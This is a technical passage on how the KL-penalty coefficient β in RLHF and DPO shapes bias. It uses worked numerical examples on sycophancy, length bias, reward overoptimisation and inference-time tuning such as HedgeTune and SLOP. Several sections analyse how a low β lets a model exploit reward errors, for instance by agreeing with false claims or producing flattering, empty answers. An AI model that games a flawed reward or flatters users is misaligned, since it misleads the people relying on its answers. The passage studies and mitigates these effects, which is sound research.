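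The average score of a type of answer predicts whether training makes it more common only while the penalty is strong. At a low β, the highest-scoring answers matter most, and they can favor a different behavior than the averages do. Suppose the reference model agrees with a false claim half the time and corrects it the other half. Corrections all score 1. Agreeing answers score 0, except for one in a hundred, perhaps an unusually warm and fluent one, that scores 3. At a high β, the optimal policy agrees less often than the reference model, but as β approaches zero, it agrees almost every time.

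| β | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| 2 | 39% |
| 1 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.2 | 99.5% |

A developer who tried β = 2 and β = 1 would conclude that weakening the penalty reduces sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues proved that such reversals are possible and found that the scores of agreeing and correcting answers can be skewed to different degrees. Their experiments don't establish how often real training runs reach the point of reversal.

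They also argue that a model confident in its own knowledge hardly becomes more sycophantic, because the shift is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is how often the reference model agrees. This is much less reassuring at a low β than at a high one. If the reference model agrees 1% of the time and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 more than every correction, the trained model agrees 1.6% of the time at β = 1, but 60% of the time at β = 0.1.

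### Whether the reward model is to blame

One could object that the reward model is to blame rather than β, since a reward model that didn't favour length or agreement wouldn't produce these biases at any β. The remedy would then be better labels and a better reward model. Xiao and colleagues take this approach in an appendix, where they separate bias in the data and the reward model from the bias of RLHF itself. They prove that with the true distribution of comparisons, the reward that minimises the Bradley-Terry loss is the true reward.

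That proof's guarantee is limited because the true reward reproduces people's choices, including any taste for familiar wording or for agreement. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) applies this point to Zhang and colleagues' result, noting that a perfectly estimated reward can keep the bias towards conventional answers and that more preference data doesn't remove it. Shapira and colleagues likewise attribute sycophancy to the preferences themselves, not to a failure in modelling them. They conjecture that it gets worse when the people who write the prompts also label the answers, since those people tend to share the mistakes in the prompts.

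The length bias comes more clearly from the reward model. In the WebGPT dataset, labellers chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72 among answers to the same question. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs and were confident mainly on easy ones, where labellers usually preferred the longer answer. When a reward model was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer answer higher.

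β determines how strongly a reward error affects the model, whatever the error's source. If the reward model scores agreement 0.1 too high, the error multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.1 at β = 1, by 2.7 at β = 0.1 and by 148 at β = 0.02. Lowering β without changing the reward model can therefore turn a harmless flaw into the most obvious feature of the model's behavior. The objection is right about where the bias comes from, but the choice of β can still do harm.

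A developer has to decide which of the two to change, and Singhal and colleagues tried both. They changed the data in two ways. Balancing removed pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. Augmentation added pairs in which an answer to the right question beat an answer to a different question. The table gives the average answer length after PPO and, in brackets, how often the judges preferred the result to the standard run.

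| Dataset | β raised from 0.04 to 0.12 | Balanced data | Augmented data |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 120 tokens (45%) | no result | 139 tokens (49%) |
| Stack | 250 tokens (45%) | 148 tokens (57%) | 256 tokens (58%) |
| RLCD | 97 tokens (43%) | 82 tokens (44%) | 112 tokens (44%) |

According to the judges, changing the data worked at least as well as raising β on every dataset, and clearly better on Stack. But it didn't work reliably. After balancing, the WebGPT reward model picked the preferred answer only 52.6% of the time, barely above chance, and the RLCD reward model still favoured length, with a correlation of 0.62. Augmentation on Stack improved the judges' verdict but didn't shorten the answers. When the data can't be fixed, a higher β at least limits the effect of the reward model's errors, as it did for length on WebGPT.

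Shapira and colleagues propose correcting the reward directly by subtracting a fixed amount from every answer that agrees with a false claim. They derive the smallest correction that keeps training from making the model more sycophantic than the reference model:

β · log(average of exp(reward/β) over agreeing answers / the same average over corrections)

or zero if this is negative. The averages are over the reference model's answers. If agreement always scores 0.5 too high, the correction is 0.5 at every β. But in the example where one agreeing answer in a hundred scores 3, the correction is zero at β = 1 and 1.08 at β = 0.2. A team that tuned its correction at one β and later lowered β could find sycophancy returning.

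The method also needs a program that detects when an answer agrees with the user's belief. This is hard when the user only hints at the belief or the answer endorses it through what it includes or leaves out. Any consistent mistake by the detector becomes a new systematic error in the reward, which a low β also magnifies.

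## When changing the coefficient hardly changes bias

A low β can magnify a reward error enormously, yet changing β may barely change the trained model. Xiao and colleagues call the effect of β "relatively minor" when reward/β approximates the true reward well. That could mean that the model's bias is small, or that the bias barely responds to β. Neither implies the other, so a model can be badly biased even if changing β hardly changes its bias.

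Here, the bias on a pair of answers is the gap between the model's implied preference probability for one answer and the share of people who prefer it. Sensitivity is how much that probability shifts when β changes by a small percentage.

### The sensitivity formula

Write p for the implied preference probability. At the optimum, the log-odds of p equal the reference model's log-odds plus margin/β, where the margin is the learned one. If β changes slightly, the log-odds change by

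−(margin/β) × (change in β)/β

A small change in log-odds changes a probability by p(1 − p) times as much, because that is the slope of the logistic function. Therefore

change in p ≈ −p(1 − p) × (margin/β) × (change in β)/β

The share of people who prefer the answer appears nowhere in this formula, so a developer can't infer the bias from the sensitivity.

For the coffee example at β = 1, p(1 − p) is 0.21 and margin/β is 0.847. By the formula, cutting β by 10% raises coffee's share by 1.8 percentage points, and the exact figure is 1.9. With an even reference model, p is most sensitive to a given percentage change in β when margin/β is about 1.54, which puts p at 82%. A 1% cut in β then raises p by only 0.22 percentage points.

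### Near-ties

If the learned margin is far below β, margin/β is close to zero and changing β has little effect. For a 51 to 49 preference, the margin is 0.04. With an accurate reward and an even reference model, cutting β from 1 to 0.9 raises the probability of the majority's answer from 51.0% to 51.1%, and halving β raises it to 52%. But the margin is only small relative to β. At β = 0.02, the same margin raises the probability to 88%.

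The bias is small here only because people are nearly evenly split too. Suppose instead that 80% of people prefer one answer, but the reward model learns a margin of only 0.02. The trained model gives that answer 50.5% of the time at β = 1 and 51% at β = 0.5, both about 29 points below 80%.

### Saturation

When p is close to 0 or 1, p(1 − p) is tiny. In the coffee example, cutting β from 0.1 to 0.09 raises coffee's share by only about 0.01 percentage points, from 99.979% to 99.992%. The bias at β = 0.1 is already 29.98 points, and it can't exceed 30.

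Raising β to 1 would lower coffee's share to 70%, but a developer who tried only 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15 would find it above 99.6% every time and might conclude that β hardly matters. The developer could have seen the effect in the log-odds, which keep changing even when the probability barely does. Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 doubles the log-odds and reduces tea from one answer in 4,800 to one in 23 million.

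### A dominant reference model

Suppose people prefer one text to another by 70 to 30, but the reference model makes the preferred text 20 nats less likely. With an accurate reward, the trained model's log-odds for the preferred text are −20 + 0.847/β.

| β | Log-odds of the preferred text | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −19.2 | 5 in a billion |
| 0.5 | −18.3 | 11 in a billion |
| 0.05 | −3.1 | 4.5% |
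| 0.04 | 1.2 | 76% |
| 0.02 | 22.4 | all but 1 in 5 billion |

Halving β from 1 to 0.5 has no effect observable by sampling, but lowering it from 0.05 to 0.04 reverses the choice. Near the crossing point, a 1% cut in β moves p by about 5 points, far more than is possible with an even reference model. Test results at β = 1 and β = 0.5 therefore would not predict what happens at the values developers commonly use.

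Gaps of this size are probably common, since Xiao and colleagues often found the reference model's implied probabilities clustered near 0 and 1. They suggest length as the cause, and differences in length could easily produce such gaps. For Llama-2-7B after ordinary RLHF at β = 1, they report an entropy of 1.05, presumably in nats per token. At that rate, 19 extra tokens lower a text's log probability by about 20 nats.

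Implied probabilities may cluster near 0% and 100% even when the texts are the same length. If each token's log-probability varied independently with a standard deviation of 1 nat, the gap between two 100-token texts would have a standard deviation of about 14 nats, and only about 12% of such pairs would have an implied probability between 10% and 90%. Real tokens aren't independent, but comparing only texts of equal length probably wouldn't remove the clustering.

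This applies to individual texts. Coffee's total share across all its wordings can still change with β as it does in the simple example, so a developer who cares about opinions should group texts by the opinion they express before measuring sensitivity.

### Training that stops far from the optimum

The sensitivity formula assumes that training has finished. In a short run, the effective β, which describes where the model ended up, depends mostly on the number and size of the updates. With an even reference model, ten steps of the idealised update from earlier, at a step size of 0.1, bring the probability of coffee to 63% at β = 1 and 69% at β = 0.1. At the optimum, the probabilities would be 70% and 99.98%.

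The bias in this example happens to be small, but early stopping doesn't generally make it small. The log-odds identity suggests that stopping early leaves more of the bias that comes from the reference model, whereas Xiao and colleagues say it can reduce that bias, though not remove it. With a reference model that says coffee 20% of the time, full training at β = 1 raises coffee to 37%. A run that stops halfway, in log-odds, raises it only to 28%, further from the 70% that people want. Early stopping does help against the exaggeration that a low β causes, because training may end before the model's preferences become extreme.

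### Where the bias itself is small

The bias is small across pairs of every strength only when three conditions hold together: the reward has a pure scale error or none, β matches the scale factor, and the reference model is nearly even on the pairs in question. (Errors can also cancel on a single pair, but the same β won't cancel them on others.)

Coffee's share is sensitive to β in the earlier example with margins four times too large. Cutting β from the correct value of 4 to 3.6 raises the share from 70% to 72%, and cutting it to 2 raises the share to 84%. At the correct setting, the sensitivity is about 80% of the maximum possible with an even reference model. A developer who sees no difference from small changes in β should therefore suspect one of the other cases, unless people's preferences are also nearly tied.

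| Case | Is the bias small? | Is the sensitivity small? | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-tie in the learned reward | Only if people and the reference model are also nearly even | Yes, until β falls towards the margin | Ask people about pairs that the reward model scores almost equally |
| Saturation | No, unless people are nearly unanimous for the same answer | Yes in probability, no in log-odds | Compare log-odds, or try a β ten times larger |
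| Dominant reference model | Usually not | Yes, except near the β where the choice reverses | Compare the reference log-odds with margin/β |
| Training stopped early | It depends on where the run stopped | Yes | Train longer at the same β and see whether p moves |
| Pure scale error, matched β, even reference model | Yes | No, unless the pair is nearly tied or nearly unanimous | Compare p with the share of people on new pairs |

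These checks work only on individual pairs, because an average can hide large changes. Suppose that on half the prompts 70% of people prefer coffee, and on the other half 70% prefer tea. If the reward is accurate and the reference model is equally likely to choose either drink on every prompt, the trained model chooses coffee 50% of the time overall at every β, but at β = 0.1 it chooses the majority's drink almost every time on each prompt.

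### Choosing β with fresh human judgements

A faulty reward model can't be used to choose the best β. The most direct alternative is to train a model at each of several values of β, collect new human comparisons of their answers, and keep the value whose answers people prefer. Stiennon and colleagues did something similar for summaries, training models to different KL divergences from the supervised model and having labelers judge the results. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* recounts that quality rose at first and then fell as the models overfitted the reward.

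The effect of changing β depends on the percentage change, so the values in a sweep should differ by a constant factor, such as two or three. Closely spaced values also waste labels, because the differences between their results can be too small to detect. With 400 comparisons, the 95% margin of error on a win rate is about 5 points, which is larger than the 1.9-point change in the coffee example.

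A win rate also measures average quality rather than how well the model matches the distribution of people's preferences. If 70% of people prefer coffee to tea, a model that always says coffee beats one that always says tea 70% of the time, so choosing the coefficient by win rate would favour collapse onto the majority answer. A developer who wants to represent minority preferences has to ask several people about each pair and compare their choices with the model's implied probabilities.

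A developer can avoid training a model for every β by using the mixing method from *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, described earlier. The method imitates training at β/λ by giving a single trained model a weight of λ and the reference model a weight of 1 − λ.

The researchers tested the approximation on Reddit summaries. They trained a T5-Large model at β = 0.1, then used λ from 0.5 to 10 to imitate values of β from 0.2 down to 0.01. For comparison, they also retrained the model at each of those values. PaLM 2, a Google language model, judged the summaries for 1,000 prompts. The realigned and retrained models had similar win rates, even at values well below 0.1, and both sets of results showed that 0.1 was too high. This counts against the suspicion that the two kinds of model would differ a lot, which was based on how little the Llama-2-7B runs moved. However, similar win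 rates don't show that the models had similar probabilities for particular answers.

Another of their experiments shows why people sweeping the coefficient also need to read the model's outputs. The model had to rewrite a list of arguments as prose without adding anything. At λ = 0.011 (β = 9) it invented claims, and at λ = 2 it did the task properly. At λ = 5 it copied the arguments word for word and became incoherent.

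Mixing doubles the time and memory needed to generate text, so the researchers suggest using it to find a promising β and then retraining only at that value. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) instead describes training a single model to imitate the mixture.

### Steering towards a KL target

A developer can also choose a KL divergence and let β adjust itself, as Ziegler and colleagues did in some runs. A simple controller measures the divergence after each batch, calculates its relative distance from the target, and multiplies β by

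1 + K × (KL − target)/target

where K is a small positive number. Capping the relative distance stops one noisy batch from changing β too much.

A controller that adjusts β to reach a target KL cancels out the reward's scale. If every reward doubles, the controller settles at twice the β and the optimal policy stays the same. With a reference model that picks coffee half the time and a target of 0.082 nats, the trained policy would pick coffee 70% of the time whether the reward was accurate or four times too large.

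But 0.082 is the right target only because 70% of people prefer coffee, which is what the developer was trying to learn from the reward. If the reward model wrongly favoured tea, the same controller would produce 70% tea at the same divergence. A KL target makes runs comparable but doesn't show whether the policy moved in the right direction. As Kwa and colleagues warned, heavy-tailed reward errors make a KL target even riskier.

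### A separate β for each pair

One β can't suit every pair, so some variants of DPO adjust it during training. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* introduces ε-DPO, which works on individual pairs as follows:

1. Use the mixing trick to estimate the model's log-odds for the preferred answer at two nearby values, β/(1 + ε) and β/(1 − ε).
2. If the log-odds rise steadily as β falls, use the lower value for this pair. If they fall steadily as β falls, use the higher one. Otherwise leave β alone.
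3. Update the model, then set the starting β for the next batch to the average of the values just used.

For whole answers, the mixed log-odds rise with λ exactly when the current model gives the preferred answer higher log-odds over the rejected one than the reference model does. So ε-DPO lowers β on pairs where training has moved the model towards the preferred answer, and raises it where the model has moved the other way. Mixing token by token can change the outcome in close cases. A higher β increases the gradient of DPO's loss, so the pairs that the model still gets wrong have more influence on training.

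With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the method beat ordinary DPO on two of three general chat benchmarks. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 46.4%, compared with 40.3% for DPO, and its Arena-Hard win rate was 36.7%, compared with 32.6%. Both methods scored 8.0 on MT-Bench. With a Mistral model, the adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 26.8% to 35.6%, but the Arena-Hard score rose only from 16.3% to 17.2%, well below the 22.6% of a rival method, CPO.

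These gains probably do not come from finding the right β for each pair. An earlier method, β-DPO, follows roughly the opposite rule, raising β when the model's margins are large, and it also beat DPO on the adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score, with 43.4%. The average β in ε-DPO can also drift. If 70% of the pairs in each batch used the lower value and 30% the higher one, with ε at 0.01, β would halve in about 180 batches. A fair test would compare ε-DPO with ordinary DPO whose β falls on the same schedule.

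ε-DPO also doesn't check the labels. If labelers chose an answer because it was long, the method treats that choice as correct. Once the model has learned it, β goes down, which raises DPO's target log-odds for that pair.

### Tuning after training

The remaining methods sample several answers from the language model and use the reward model to choose one. They don't change the language model's weights, so a developer can adjust the strength of the reward without training anything. Soft best-of-n draws n answers and picks one, with probability proportional to exp(reward/β). As n grows, this approaches the optimal policy for that β.

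According to the covariance formula from the previous section, lowering β raises the average true reward g as long as true and learned reward are positively correlated among the policy's own answers. The best β is where their covariance reaches zero. Suppose a reference model gives ordinary answers 90% of the time, good ones 9.9% and flattering, empty ones 0.1%. Their learned rewards are 0, 1 and 2, but their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1.

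| β | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| No use of the reward | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 0.35 | 0.49 |
| 0.2 | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | −0.99 |

The covariance is zero at β = 0.35. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, derive the same condition for soft best-of-n and call this point the hacking threshold. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds it in four steps:

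1. Collect answers with both learned and true scores.
2. Replace each learned score with its percentile.
3. Estimate how the average true score changes as the reward gets more weight.
4. Search for the weight at which that rate of change is zero.

Khalaf and colleagues support the search with a theorem that, as the learned reward gets more weight, the average true reward either moves steadily in one direction or turns only once. They state the theorem for any bounded true reward, but it is false in that generality. Suppose an answer's true reward is 1 if its learned score is between the 50th and 80th percentiles or above the 99th, and 0 otherwise. Under ordinary best-of-n, the average true reward then turns twice, rising from 0.31 at n = 1 to 0.42 at n = 3, falling to 0.18 at n = 15, and rising again to 0.63 at n = 100. For best-of-n, a single peak is guaranteed if the true reward rises and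 then falls as the learned score increases. Without that assumption, a developer should plot the whole curve, because the search could stop at a minor peak or at the bottom of a dip.

One synthetic test used 60,000 sampled answers to one prompt and reversed the relationship between learned and true scores at the top. With only the top 5% reversed, tuned soft best-of-n averaged about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. Another experiment used small reward models trained on the labels of a larger one, AlpacaRM, which stood in for the truth. When overoptimisation appeared, HedgeTune found a useful threshold. When a reward model disagreed with AlpacaRM throughout, the best policy was the reference model itself, which corresponds to an infinite β.

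HedgeTune needs true scores for its calibration sample, which in practice come from human judgements or an expensive judge model. Its weight also applies to percentiles, so a developer can't convert it directly into a β for training on the raw reward.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, also adjust the temperature of the reference model. Their policy has log-odds of

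v × log-odds of the reference model + w × margin

Ordinary RLHF fixes v at 1 and sets w to 1/β. (The paper writes α for v and β for w.) If both weights can vary, a developer can reduce the influence of a lopsided reference model without exaggerating the reward, as Slocum and colleagues propose doing in training.

To choose the weights, Wang and colleagues sample answers to a small set of prompts, score them with the true reward, and start with both weights at 1. They then use gradient ascent to increase the average true reward that the weights would produce. An optional penalty stops the weights from growing without limit. The same procedure works for a pool of several language and reward models, hence the name sharpened logarithmic opinion pool (SLOP).

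They tested it on ScienceQA, which has multiple-choice science questions, using 200 questions for calibration and 4,041 for testing. The reference model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, was right 63.4% of the time, and the researchers built artificial reward models of varying accuracy. The combination generally did better than either the reference model or the reward alone. When the reward was very accurate, v fell close to zero. When the reward's accuracy was below 40%, roughly the level of guessing, w became negative, because a reward that reliably picks wrong answers is still informative. With v fixed at 1 and w not allowed below zero, which they describe as essentially HedgeTune, the best w was zero, and no positive β could have used that information.

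Results on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, were more mixed. The researchers pooled four small language models and had one of them generate the candidate answers. When Qwen2-1.5B generated them, accuracy averaged 44% without the pool, 64% with SLOP sampling and 63% with the best version of best-of-n. When Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest model, generated them, SLOP sampling reached 83.9% and best-of-n 84.5%.

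Each of these questions has a correct answer, so concentrating on one answer is desirable. In a simplified two-answer case, Wang and colleagues show that maximising accuracy by sampling pushes the weights towards infinity, which amounts to letting β fall to zero. On a matter of taste, a model trained with the same objective would recommend coffee every time. To preserve the 70/30 split, the calibration step would have to reward agreement with the share of people who chose each answer, rather than reward the average score.
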